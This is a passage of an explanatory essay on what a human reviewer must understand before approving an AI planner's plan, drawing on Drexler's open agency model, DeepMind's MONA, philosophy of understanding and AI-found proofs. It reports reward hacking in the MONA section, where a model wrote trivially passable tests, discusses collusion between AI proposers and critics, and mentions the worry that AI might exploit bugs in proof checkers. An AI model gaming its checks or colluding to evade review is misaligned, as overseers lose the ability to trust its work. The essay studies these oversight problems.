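# What it means for a human reviewer to understand a plan

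## Plans, reviewers and the demand for understanding

A plan is a proposed set of actions, with their order and conditions, meant to bring about a stated goal. The planner is the person or AI system that produces it. Planners often need approval before they can act. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, a county engineer needs a vote of the council, and a software agent may have to wait for its user to press a button. The reviewer is the human who must approve a plan before anyone carries it out.

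Reviewers have long had to approve plans from people who knew more than they did. AI planners make this harder, because an AI system can produce a long, technical plan in minutes and may know the subject better than anyone available to check its work. One safeguard is to require reviewers to understand a plan before approving it, but this requirement is ambiguous because a reviewer can understand some aspects of a plan and not others. For example, a reviewer may know exactly what the steps are but not why they are there, or may know what the plan will probably achieve but not what else the planner could have proposed.

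### Approval before action

People separate planning from execution because a plan is easy to change before it is carried out. A reviewer can then refuse it, amend it or pass it to someone who knows more. An unexecuted plan can still do some harm, since a persuasive document can change what people do, but it is much easier to contain than an action.

Users of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, already work this way to some extent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use such agents, found four forms of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it in real time and reviewing the result. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a planning tool for agents that run in a text terminal. It lets the user correct a long plan before the resource-intensive work begins.

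Approving a plan also spares the reviewer from approving every action in it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving each action as impossible once agents' chains of actions are long enough, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users approve prompt after prompt so that an agent can continue, and eventually stop looking closely at what they approve. One considered decision about a plan may well be worth more than many reflexive approvals.

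A reviewer who approves a high-level plan gives up detail, and so cannot catch a low-level argument error, meaning a wrong value that the agent passes to a command, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. If the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the same work calls the exchange "notification rather than control". A plan can also change after the reviewer has approved it, so *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems keep their boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan, and that they separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

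### The open agency model

Eric Drexler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made a more ambitious case for the separation with his open agency model. He contrasts it with an older picture of advanced AI, the unitary agent, in which a single system holds its own goals, makes its own plans and acts on them. A unitary agent's plans stay inside it, possibly unreadable and "in effect secret", so nobody can review them.

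An open agency divides a task among people and AI systems. Suppose a company wants a new factory, one of the tasks that Drexler thinks the model suits. People write down the goal, with a budget and other limits, and give it as a prompt to several generative models, which return many different plans. Most are discarded, as most outputs of generative models already are. Other systems, independent of the ones that wrote the plans, compare them and look for faults, and a human chooses one. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small increments, each with a schedule and a budget, while monitoring systems report to people, who can revise the plan as results come in. In his 2023 essay *Role Architectures*, Drexler writes that "choice is a human function", which AI systems support with evaluation and explanation. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, from January 2025, the systems also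 compete, with proposers trying to write the best plans and critiques, advisers to identify problems, and executing agents to deliver on time and within budget.

Drexler does not recommend the full pattern for every task. A single agent is enough for tasks that need fast decisions, such as playing board games or driving a car. He thinks people already follow roughly this pattern when an AI system suggests itineraries for a trip and then makes the reservations they pick.

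The model describes roles, and arbitrarily capable AI systems could fill any or all of them. The arrangement's safety is supposed to come from limited stakes, since it cannot come from keeping each component weak. No single proposal, criticism, explanation or action should be able to do much damage by itself, so AI systems that "usually do approximately what humans intend" would be good enough.

The critics might collude with the proposers. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, collusion is easy among a few similar systems that communicate freely and meet repeatedly, but hard among many different systems with restricted channels, especially where one defector is enough to spoil it. A designer who uses a variety of critics automatically gets most of the conditions that make collusion hard. This argument is reasonable, but it is in tension with *Role Architectures*, which allows a single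 model to fill all the roles, in some cases with little more than a change of prompt. Copies of one model are about as similar as actors can be, and Drexler himself lists similarity among the things that help collusion, so the protection requires real variety among the critics.

In an online comment, Drexler also responds to the blunter objection that anyone who splits a system into services will either leave out what is essential to intelligence or end up with one service capable enough to pose the whole alignment problem (getting a capable AI system to pursue what people intend) on its own. He replies that his argument never assumed limited intelligence, only that collusion among very capable systems is fragile under conditions that are natural to implement. This reply addresses collusion better than it addresses a single brilliant planner whose proposal neither the critics nor the reviewer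 can fully assess.

Much can depend on how well a reviewer understands the plan itself, but Drexler asks for fairly little. The agents that will execute a plan must be able to understand it as actions. Humans may be able to read it too, "with caveats", and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. He thinks it is less important to understand how the planner arrived at the plan.

### A rule that requires understanding

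A legibility rule turns the preference for well-explained plans into a requirement that nobody carry out a plan unless a human reviewer understands it. Drexler does not state his model as a rule this strict. A training method from Google DeepMind comes close to such a rule in a different way.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a known weakness of reinforcement learning, which trains an AI agent by rewarding what it does. The agent can learn a multi-step plan that earns a high reward but that its designers would object to if they understood it, and they might not understand the plans of a sufficiently capable agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow later. Under Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the method the paper proposes, an action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it improves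 future prospects, and its actual later results never affect that reward. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to make an early move whose value the overseer cannot see.

In one of the MONA experiments, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the training process graded against those same tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did much better on the separate tests. The task had only two steps and was designed to exhibit the problem, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how well it would work on a plan for a factory.

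MONA removes a training incentive to learn opaque plans, whereas a legibility rule would stop a particular plan at review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that under either approach, people who limit an agent to strategies they understand will also lose good strategies they don't understand. Their example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder, but after the game they recognised it as brilliant. The researchers judged the risks from the systems of early 2025 to be limited, so they did not recommend MONA for those systems and presented it as preparation for much stronger ones.

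Move 37 also shows that the rule's key word is ambiguous. Everyone watching could see where AlphaGo had placed its stone, but not why the move was good or where it would lead. A legibility rule that required reviewers to know only the action would have allowed the move, while one that required them to know its reasons or likely results would have blocked it.

The two proposals above differ in the same way. Drexler calls plans interpretable, meaning at least that some downstream agent can act on them. Farquhar and colleagues write of strategies that the overseer understands, but the agent's reward includes the overseer's forecast that an action will prove useful. An overseer could make that forecast well from experience of similar actions without being able to explain any of them.

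A reviewer who "understands the plan" might understand at least four things. Step-level understanding is knowing what each action is, in what order the actions happen and under what conditions. Understanding the rationale is knowing what each step contributes to a later step or to the goal, and which considerations actually led the planner to choose this plan. Understanding the predicted consequences is knowing what is likely to happen if someone carries out the plan, including side effects, and how likely each outcome is. Understanding why the rejected alternatives are worse is knowing which other plans the planner considered or could have considered, including doing nothing, and what counts against each.

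A reviewer can have any of these without the others, and a rule that doesn't specify which it requires will in practice require only the easiest. That is probably knowledge of the steps, because the planner has to write them down anyway if other agents are to execute them. The planner's own reasons are among the hardest to learn. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, why an agent chose a tool or modified a plan can be unanswerable in practice. A strict rule about reasons could therefore block many plans that a rule about steps would allow.

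Even when a rule names the kind of understanding it requires, two further things remain uncertain. The first is how deep the understanding must be, since a reviewer may be able to use an explanation to infer, predict and object, or may merely have heard it. The second is who has to understand. The rule refers to a human reviewer, as if one person had to understand the whole plan, but large projects have seldom worked that way. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler takes as his precedent human institutions, with their planning teams, decision-makers and operational units. He observes that "No single person understands everything" in such an undertaking, and that spacecraft built this way still reach the Moon. This is a reason not to require one person to understand everything, but it doesn't settle how much the person who signs must understand, or whose word that person may rely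 on for the rest.

### The hospital records

The following case is invented, figures included. A hospital group asks an AI planner to move its patient records to a new data centre. A human reviewer at the group must approve a plan before any work starts. The planner proposes Plan A, which has four steps:

1. Copy the records to the new data centre.
2. Give the planner's maintenance account write access to both sites, so that it can repair mismatches, meaning records that differ between the old copy and the new one. Write access is permission to change records as well as read them.
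3. Switch the clinics over to the new data centre on day 9.
4. Delete the old copy 14 days later.

Plan A costs $1.20m, and the planner forecasts a 2% chance of an outage longer than four hours.

In the alternative, Plan B, hospital staff repair the mismatches. It takes 12 days and costs $1.25m, and the forecast chance of an outage longer than four hours is 3%.

Plan A gives no date on which the maintenance account's access ends.

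## Grasping an explanation and being told it

A reviewer can hear a correct explanation of a plan, remember it and repeat it to a colleague, and still be unable to do anything else with it. She knows that the plan contains a certain step and what reason the planner gave for it, but she lacks grasp, the ability to put the explanation to use. Philosophers disagree about what this ability is and whether it is anything more than extra knowledge.

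### What grasp adds

The philosopher Alison Hills gives a list of the abilities involved in her paper "Understanding Why" (2016). Let p be some fact and q the reason why p. Someone who understands why p believes that p and that q is why p, and in the right circumstances can also:

1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in their own words;
3. conclude from q that p is true, or probably true;
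4. conclude from a similar reason, q′, that a similar fact, p′, is true or probably true;
5. give q as the explanation when they learn that p;
6. give q′ as the explanation when they learn that p′.

The fourth ability is easiest to see in an everyday case. Someone leaves a fridge door open overnight and the milk goes sour. A father tells his small son that the milk is sour because the door was open, and the boy can now repeat this. A week later the power fails for a whole day while the fridge door stays shut. To work out what has happened to the milk, the boy has to understand that the open door mattered only because it let the fridge warm up, and that milk spoils faster when it is warm. A fridge without power also warms up, though more slowly with the door shut, and a day is probably long enough for the milk to go sour. If the boy knows only what his father told him, he may well think the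 milk is fine because the door was shut.

Hills's list concerns a single fact and its reason. Catherine Elgin (2018), in *Models in Scientific Understanding*, defines understanding of a whole topic. On her definition, a person understands a topic when they endorse, on reflection, a connected network of commitments about it. A commitment here is something the person is willing and able to use in reasoning, whether or not they believe it is strictly true. The commitments must fit together and support one another, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They must also rest on fact, respond properly to evidence, and let the person draw non-trivial inferences, argue and perhaps act.

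A plan is more like a topic than a single fact. A reviewer might be able to explain each step of the hospital's Plan A without seeing how the steps affect one another. Suppose the planner says it will keep the old copy of the records for 14 days so clinics can go back to it if the new data centre fails. If the reviewer connects this with the switch on day 9, she will ask whether records entered after the switch also reach the old copy. If they don't, going back on day 15 would lose six days of entries.

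Elgin adds that understanding need not consist of truths. Scientific models leave some things out and distort others, and she calls them felicitous falsehoods because their inaccuracies help people see a pattern and do no harm for the purpose at hand. A diagram of the hospital's move, with two boxes and an arrow between them, is a felicitous falsehood for someone thinking about the order of events, but it would mislead someone thinking about who can change the records.

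Some philosophers reject this part of her view. *True Enough, by Catherine Z. Elgin*, a 2020 critique of the book in which she developed it, argues that her account mishandles the contributions that false claims make to science and makes some simple comparisons of understanding impossible. *The truth about better understanding?* defends a theory on which understanding must be true. Whichever side is right, a reviewer who relies on a simplified picture needs to know where it would lead to a wrong conclusion about the plan.

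### Whether understanding is only a kind of knowledge

Reductionists hold that understanding why something happened is just knowing why it happened, which means knowing its causes or a correct explanation of it. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues against them with two cases, both about a house that burns down because of faulty wiring.

In one case, a house burns down because of its wiring, and the owner tells his young son the cause. The boy has the answer from a reliable source, so he seems to know why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. In a second case, the owner learns the cause by asking a person in uniform, who happens to be the only real fire officer in a crowd of people dressed as fire officers for a party. Many philosophers think this kind of luck prevents him from knowing the cause, since anyone else in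 the crowd might have told him something false. Yet he seems to understand why his house burned down.

Reductionists can answer that the boy knows one link in a causal chain and his father knows several. If the boy also learned that a bad connection heats up when current flows through it, and that the heat can ignite wood, he would understand. They accept that understanding takes ability, but they hold that any other knowledge does too. Knowing that a cat is on the mat, for example, takes the ability to see it. On their view, understanding why takes only the abilities a person needs to know a correct explanation.

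Their opponents distinguish the abilities a person uses to acquire a belief from the abilities a person gains by understanding something. We judge whether someone knows a fact by how they came to believe it, and whether they understand it by what they can now do. This seems to answer the point about extra links well, because the boy could memorize the extra sentences and be no better at reasoning about fires. A reductionist might reply that he wouldn't then really know them, but this builds Hills's abilities into the meaning of "know", and much of the remaining disagreement is about that word.

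Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that a person can have an accurate explanation, for example by rote, but not understand it because they can't reason with it. This is the point that matters for approving plans, because it means a record that the reviewer received and read the planner's explanation doesn't establish that she understood it.

### How much grasp a decision needs

A reviewer can grasp an explanation to different degrees. She may be able to follow an explanation but not give one, or to handle only cases that closely resemble the one she heard about. A rule that requires understanding has to specify how much is enough.

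Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, argues that understanding why something is so requires being able to use the explanation to form rational intentions across a range of conceivable conditions. This suggests that, for reviewers, the range should include the conditions that could change their decision. The hospital reviewer needn't know how the disks in the new data centre work, but she does need to be able to say what she would want done if the copying ran late or the new site failed.

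*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for decisions about whether to deploy advanced AI systems. The people making these decisions often rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. The researchers think this inference is becoming unreliable, because decision-makers are under time pressure and AI tools can now produce coherent documents that nobody understands.

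Their method separates the understanding contained in the documents from the understanding in the decision-maker's head. For the second, the decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement, which claims that her understanding is sufficient for one particular decision and backs the claim with evidence. It covers four objects:

- the safety justification, which is the argument and evidence that the system is safe to deploy;
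- the system in context, which is the system itself and the surroundings in which it will operate;
- the decision in its frame, which covers what the decision is for, its impact and what follows if it is wrong;
- the selection of the frame, which is why the organisation faces this decision and not some other.

Barrett and colleagues treat the last of these as a necessary condition. A decision-maker could understand the other three perfectly and still fail, because she might have a complete answer to the wrong question.

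For each object, the decision-maker must show five capabilities. The researchers wrote sample tests for these capabilities in a trial about an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that share a workspace with people and wants an AI coding agent to write some of the robots' software.

| Capability | What the decision-maker should be able to do | A test from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | With the safety case closed, reconstruct the ways in which the agent's code could cause harm |
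| Explain | Retell the argument in her own words | Write one page about the system and its risks for a production-line operator |
| Predict | Say how the argument would change if circumstances did | Predict the effect of changes that an expert has kept hidden, such as halving the capacity of the human overseers |
| Challenge | Find weaknesses, including simplifications that carry too much weight | Find two or three errors that an expert has planted in an analysis |
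| Revise | Say how the argument would have to change to support the decision | State what evidence would reverse the recommendation |

The same five capabilities could apply to a plan's steps, rationale, predicted consequences or rejected alternatives. Some of the tests are strict. In the prediction test, the decision-maker must get at least five of six changes right or reason well about them, and in the challenge test she must find and explain every planted error. The tests about the decision in its frame are much less strict. They rely largely on the decision-maker's own assessment or on consensus in the project group, and people who share a misunderstanding would probably pass one another.

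No executive could reconstruct every argument in a large safety case, so the method lets a decision-maker claim to grasp a part of it in either of two ways. In direct grasp, she can reconstruct, explain and defend the part herself. In warranted deference, she can't reconstruct it, but she grasps its role in the case and has defensible grounds to trust the people who produced it. She has to label each part with the mode she relies on and state her grounds wherever she defers, so readers can tell which parts she takes on trust.

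This gives some structure to Drexler's observation that no single person understands everything in a large undertaking, but it doesn't settle whether a safety rule should accept deference. Deference also requires someone to defer to, and one of RobotCorp's proposed controls had no precedent in ordinary practice, so the researchers concluded that deference couldn't resolve the doubts about it. Chains of deference cause a similar difficulty, since a chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify the executive's trust in such a chain. In one of their test questions, they ask the decision-maker what she would do if she learned that the technical team hadn't adequately understood a risk either.

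The last part of the statement lists what the decision-maker does not grasp. For each item, she records how far she grasps it (not at all, its role only, partially or fully) and, separately, whether her decision depends on grasping it. If it doesn't, the gap is harmless and she moves on. If it does, she has to close the gap, defer with stated grounds or decline to decide.

In the RobotCorp trial, the decision-maker didn't need to understand the AI model's internal architecture, because only the model's results mattered. The decision-maker understood the role of the controls that oversee the agent but not their claimed performance, and this gap did matter, because the decision depended on how well the controls worked. Another gap concerned faulty code that had already shipped in products and would stay there even after the company suspended the agent. That gap didn't matter for a decision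 to keep investing in the project, but it would matter for a decision to deploy.

For the hospital, the register might list the copying software. The reviewer doesn't need to know how it works if someone compares the records at both ends. The register would also list the planner's grounds for forecasting a 2% chance of a long outage. If the reviewer would refuse the plan if the chance were 20%, her decision depends on that forecast, so she needs to examine the grounds herself or have a reason to trust whoever did.

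All of this is still a proposal. Four people tried the method over 12 weeks, playing the roles of expert and decision-maker. They had no real evidence about RobotCorp's controls because the company is fictional. They wrote the tests but had not tried them on real decision-makers, so nobody knows how practical the tests are or how well they would separate people who understand from people who don't. One encouraging observation was that writing the statements forced team members to admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build.

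### The feeling of understanding

One member of that team wrote that they felt uneasy because the argument seemed so complete, and warned that a polished argument may make people feel they understand it before they do. Barrett and colleagues treat unease as a reason to search for hidden faults, but they don't treat comfort as evidence that there are none. A body of psychological research supports them on this point.

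Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, then at Yale, began the research and named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth in a 2002 paper. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings were lower. According to Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding*, a blog post that quotes the original paper, warning people that they would be tested reduced the drop but didn't remove it.

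The drop was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) likewise reports that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their knowledge of mechanisms. The list of steps in a plan resembles a procedure, while the account of why the steps work resembles a mechanism. None of the experiments tested reviewers of plans, but if the finding carries over, reviewers will be fairly good at judging whether they know what a plan says to do and worse at judging whether they know why it should work.

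Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, object that ambiguous rating instructions may produce some of the illusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker, who asks "How does this work?" and wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio operates. People may rate how well they can use a zipper when the experimenter means how well they can explain one. They would then be less overconfident than they seem, but this doesn't help an organisation that asks its reviewers whether they understand a plan, because reviewers can say yes and mean only that they know what the plan is supposed to do.

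Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran a more careful set of experiments online. In the second, 327 people rated their understanding of six devices from 1 to 7, and one group then had to explain how one of the devices works. That group's average rating fell from 3.47 to 3.11 for the device they had explained and from 3.47 to 3.03 for the other five. A control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead, and its ratings fell from 3.56 to 3.37, so about half of the drop was not due to explaining. In a third experiment with 264 people, which covered devices, snow, earthquakes and economic policy, the rating for the explained item fell by only 0.21, against 0.15 in the control group.

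These effects are modest, and they complicate the usual account, in which explaining something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it. On that account, explaining how a helicopter flies shouldn't reveal anything about a person's knowledge of zippers. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people generalise a sense of ignorance from one subject to others. Even so, if a person's rating of their own understanding of zippers changes after they struggle to explain helicopters, or even after some copying, it is a poor measure of what they know about zippers.

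Knowing that somebody else understands something can also raise a person's confidence that they understand it themselves. Brown University (2016) described experiments in which people read about a phenomenon and learned that scientists did or did not understand it. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave 257 volunteers very little description and reminded them that a description is not an explanation. The volunteers still rated their own understanding higher when they learned that scientists understood the phenomenon (2.10 against 1.90). The difference is small, but the volunteers had learned nothing about how the phenomenon works.

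Relying on other people's understanding is often sensible. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, describes how people make up for their sketchy theories by judging whom to rely on, and Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, attributes the success of science partly to scientists drawing on what others understand. But a reviewer may defer to an expert without noticing and mistake the expert's understanding for her own. She would then record that she grasps the explanation directly, and would never check whether she has good grounds for deferring to the expert.

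An AI planner could make this mistake more common. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people believe they know what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. It also suggests that this illusion could grow when they trust the source's authority or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. A planner that answers every question immediately, fluently and in the reviewer's own vocabulary would create all of these conditions, even if everything it said were true.

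The hospital group could easily check whether its reviewer understands the plan. A colleague could ask her, without the planner's explanation in front of her, what would happen to a record that a clinic enters on day 12 if the clinics went back to the old copy on day 15. A right answer would cover only one point in the plan, but it would be better evidence than her saying that she understands.

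## Understanding the steps

The steps of a plan are the easiest part for a reviewer to learn, and the easiest for a colleague to test her on. To understand them, she needs to know the actions, their order and their conditions. For each action, she needs to know which person or machine performs it, on what, and with what amounts or settings. The order includes which actions can overlap. The conditions include what must be true before an action starts, what ends it, and what the plan requires if it fails.

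This definition leaves out what the steps are for. Someone can follow a knitting pattern row by row, and spot a misprint that leaves a row one stitch short, without knowing whether they are making a sleeve or a leg warmer.

### What a reviewer can do with the steps

A reviewer who understands the steps can restate them, carry them out and notice a departure from them.

Restating a step shows understanding only if it goes beyond repeating the words. For example, a pharmacist can check whether a patient has understood the label "one tablet every 12 hours until finished" by asking when they will take the last tablet. A patient who counts the tablets and answers "Friday evening" has understood, because the label doesn't mention Friday and they had to work it out. A patient who answers "when I feel better" has read the label without understanding it.

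Carrying out a step also takes skill, tools and permission, which a reviewer may lack. The manager who approves the hospital's move probably can't type the commands that copy the records. But if she understands the step, she can give a competent technician instructions that leave nothing important to guesswork. Trying to write such instructions is a good way to find gaps in a plan. If the technician has to ask which records to copy first, and the plan doesn't specify an order, understanding the plan includes knowing that the order is undecided.

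Noticing departures from the plan matters most for safety, because the reviewer approved only the plan she saw. If she knows that the clinics switch over on day 9, she can object when someone switches them on day 6. But she can notice a departure only where the plan is specific. If a step is just "tidy up the old system", almost anything the planner does to the old system will count as following it.

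### One action, many descriptions

Every action has many true descriptions, and a plan can give only a few of them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe examined this fact in *Intention* (1957). In her best-known example, a man pumps water into the cistern of a house, and somebody else has poisoned the water at its source. The man is moving his arm up and down, pumping, refilling the cistern and poisoning the household. All four descriptions are of one action. As Millgram explains in a paper on the book, moving the arm is working the pump, and pumping is refilling the cistern.

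Anscombe argues that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that asking "Why?" repeatedly often brings out wider descriptions of the same action. In her example of a man pumping poisoned water, he is moving his arm because he is pumping, and he is pumping because he is refilling the water supply. He may not know about the poison. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* gives a milder case, in which a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's. A reviewer could restate the step "saw the plank in the yard", carry it out and notice if someone sawed the fence instead, without knowing that she had approved cutting up Smith's property.

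A rule that requires reviewers to understand the steps must therefore specify which description of each step they need to understand. One reasonable choice is a description that someone could act on without being told more. "Refill the cistern from the well" qualifies. "Move your arm up and down" doesn't, because it leaves out where to stand and what to hold, and "poison the household" doesn't, because it leaves out how. Drexler proposes roughly this standard when he says that the agents who will execute a plan must be able to understand it as actions. But the description that best tells the man at the pump what to do, "refill the cistern from the well," doesn't mention the poison.

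A wider description of the step would include the poison, but it would also change the kind of thing the reviewer has to know. Anscombe asks when exactly the man poisons the household, since nobody falls ill while he is pumping. Whether the wider description is true depends on the state of the water and on people drinking it later, so a reviewer who knows the step under that description knows one of the plan's consequences. There is no sharp line between a step and its consequences, and if the rule doesn't say where a step ends, whoever writes the plan will decide.

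Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job of pumping. She thinks this is not one of the answers that mark an action as intentional. Similarly, a planner might foresee a harmful side effect without aiming at it, and list only what it intends to do. The list would be accurate, but a reviewer who understood every step would know less about the harm than the planner did.

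Descriptions can also be too narrow to help. An AI agent could give its reviewer every command it intends to run, perhaps thousands, and she might understand each one without seeing that together they empty a database. A plan for human review has to group commands into steps, and the planner usually chooses the groups and their names.

### Harmless steps that combine

Suppose someone proposes this plan for cleaning a small bathroom in winter:

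1. Close the door and the window, to keep the house warm.
2. Pour bleach into the toilet and leave it for an hour.
3. Without flushing, pour in an acidic limescale remover.
4. Scrub the bowl for ten minutes.

People do each of these things safely every day, but together they are dangerous because bleach and acid react to release chlorine, a poisonous gas. Step 1 keeps the gas in the room, and step 4 keeps a person leaning over it.

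A reviewer could understand every step of this plan, correctly judge that none of the four is dangerous on its own, and approve it. To find the danger, she has to consider the steps together and know some chemistry that the plan doesn't mention. The order and conditions are part of the danger, since flushing between steps 2 and 3 would remove most of it. A reviewer who understands only the individual steps would know that nobody flushes, but not that this matters.

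The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of steps. A plan with four steps has six pairs of steps, and 11 combinations of two or more. A plan with 40 steps has 780 pairs and about a trillion combinations. Most of them are irrelevant, and an experienced reviewer will use what she knows about bleach or databases to quickly see which ones to worry about. A less experienced reviewer can read the same 40 steps just as carefully and not know which combinations to check.

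This is one reason to review a whole plan rather than approve actions as they come up. Someone who approves the bathroom plan through a series of prompts may have forgotten the bleach by the time the limescale remover appears, while someone reviewing the whole plan can see both. But this helps only if the reviewer looks for interactions between steps, and a numbered list encourages people to read one item at a time.

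### What checking a proof establishes

A mathematical proof, like a plan, is a series of steps, and mathematicians have especially good methods for checking those steps. But they have long doubted that checking a proof is the same as understanding it. In *Science and Method* (1908), Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof means checking that each inference follows the rules, a question Sierpinska takes up in her work on how people understand mathematics. Poincaré thought that a few people would be satisfied with this, but that most would also want to know why the inferences come in that order.

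When Poincaré wrote, checking a proof meant following it, so checking and understanding usually went together. That began to change with the proof of the four-colour theorem. Under the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to well over a thousand cases and having a computer check them, which was far too much work to do by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting such a proof changes what mathematicians mean by "proof", because nobody can survey the whole of it.

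A much larger case came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which people can write mathematical arguments for a computer to check. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small part of Lean called the kernel uses basic axioms of logic to check that the argument has no gaps.

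One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

- The hypothesis already had a formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts had vetted that statement.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools compared the theorem that the code proves with the statement in Mathlib and found them identical.
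- Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The checkers could contain bugs, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how this led him to write a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Some people had also wondered whether an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen any system do this unless asked.

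The checking left mathematicians confident that the hypothesis is true, but it taught them almost nothing about why. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. His attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

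Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have released the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to publish a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), posted on his blog Persiflage. He thinks Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, which is no longer the case. Nobody would be better off if Alpöge had thrown the proof away, and other people can now try to read it.

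Calegari's argument works for a theorem because a wrong proof of the Riemann hypothesis harms hardly anyone, and a right one stays right while people work to understand it. A legibility rule exists for plans because an approved plan affects the world whether or not anyone ever understands it.

Checking each step also establishes less about a plan than about a proof. If a proof's starting points are true and every inference is valid, its conclusion must be true, however long the proof is. But harmless steps can add up to a harmful plan, as they did in the bathroom plan.

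Mathematicians also know exactly what a proof has to establish before anyone starts checking it. Lean tests the code against whatever statement its author chose to prove, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out, so a person still has to check that the statement is the right one. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short and experts had agreed on it long before Alpöge's proof existed. The equivalent for a plan would be a precise statement that carrying it out will cause no harm its reviewer would refuse to accept. Nobody has written such a statement for a hospital's computers, and anyone who tried would have to foresee the harms in order to list them.

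A plan also depends on facts that its text leaves out. A proof in Lean depends only on its axioms and the definitions in its library, all of which the checker has. But a plan for moving patient records may fail because a laboratory machine in one clinic still sends its results to the old address. Checking the text will not reveal this, so somebody has to know about the machine or go and look.

A program can check some parts of a plan. For example, it can compare the two copies of the hospital's records and establish that they are identical at a given moment. A reviewer can rely on that result without understanding the copying software, because people decided in advance what "identical" means and the program has access to everything it needs to compare. The more of a plan's safety an organisation can check this way, the less its reviewers need to follow each step.

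The document that has been checked can also differ from the one people read. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down, together with a computer-checked proof in Lean. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof is a real solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't matter to the theorem. A similar mismatch in a plan could be serious. A reviewer might read a clear summary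 while the agent executed a different, more detailed version, and her understanding of the steps would then be accurate only for the summary.

### How well people judge plans they can read

A 2025 experiment tested how people judge an AI agent's plans when the steps are in plain language. The researchers recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks and a few outliers. Each participant worked on six everyday tasks with an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Participants either could edit the plan or had to accept it as written, and they either supervised each action or let the agent run on its own, which made four groups of about 60 people.

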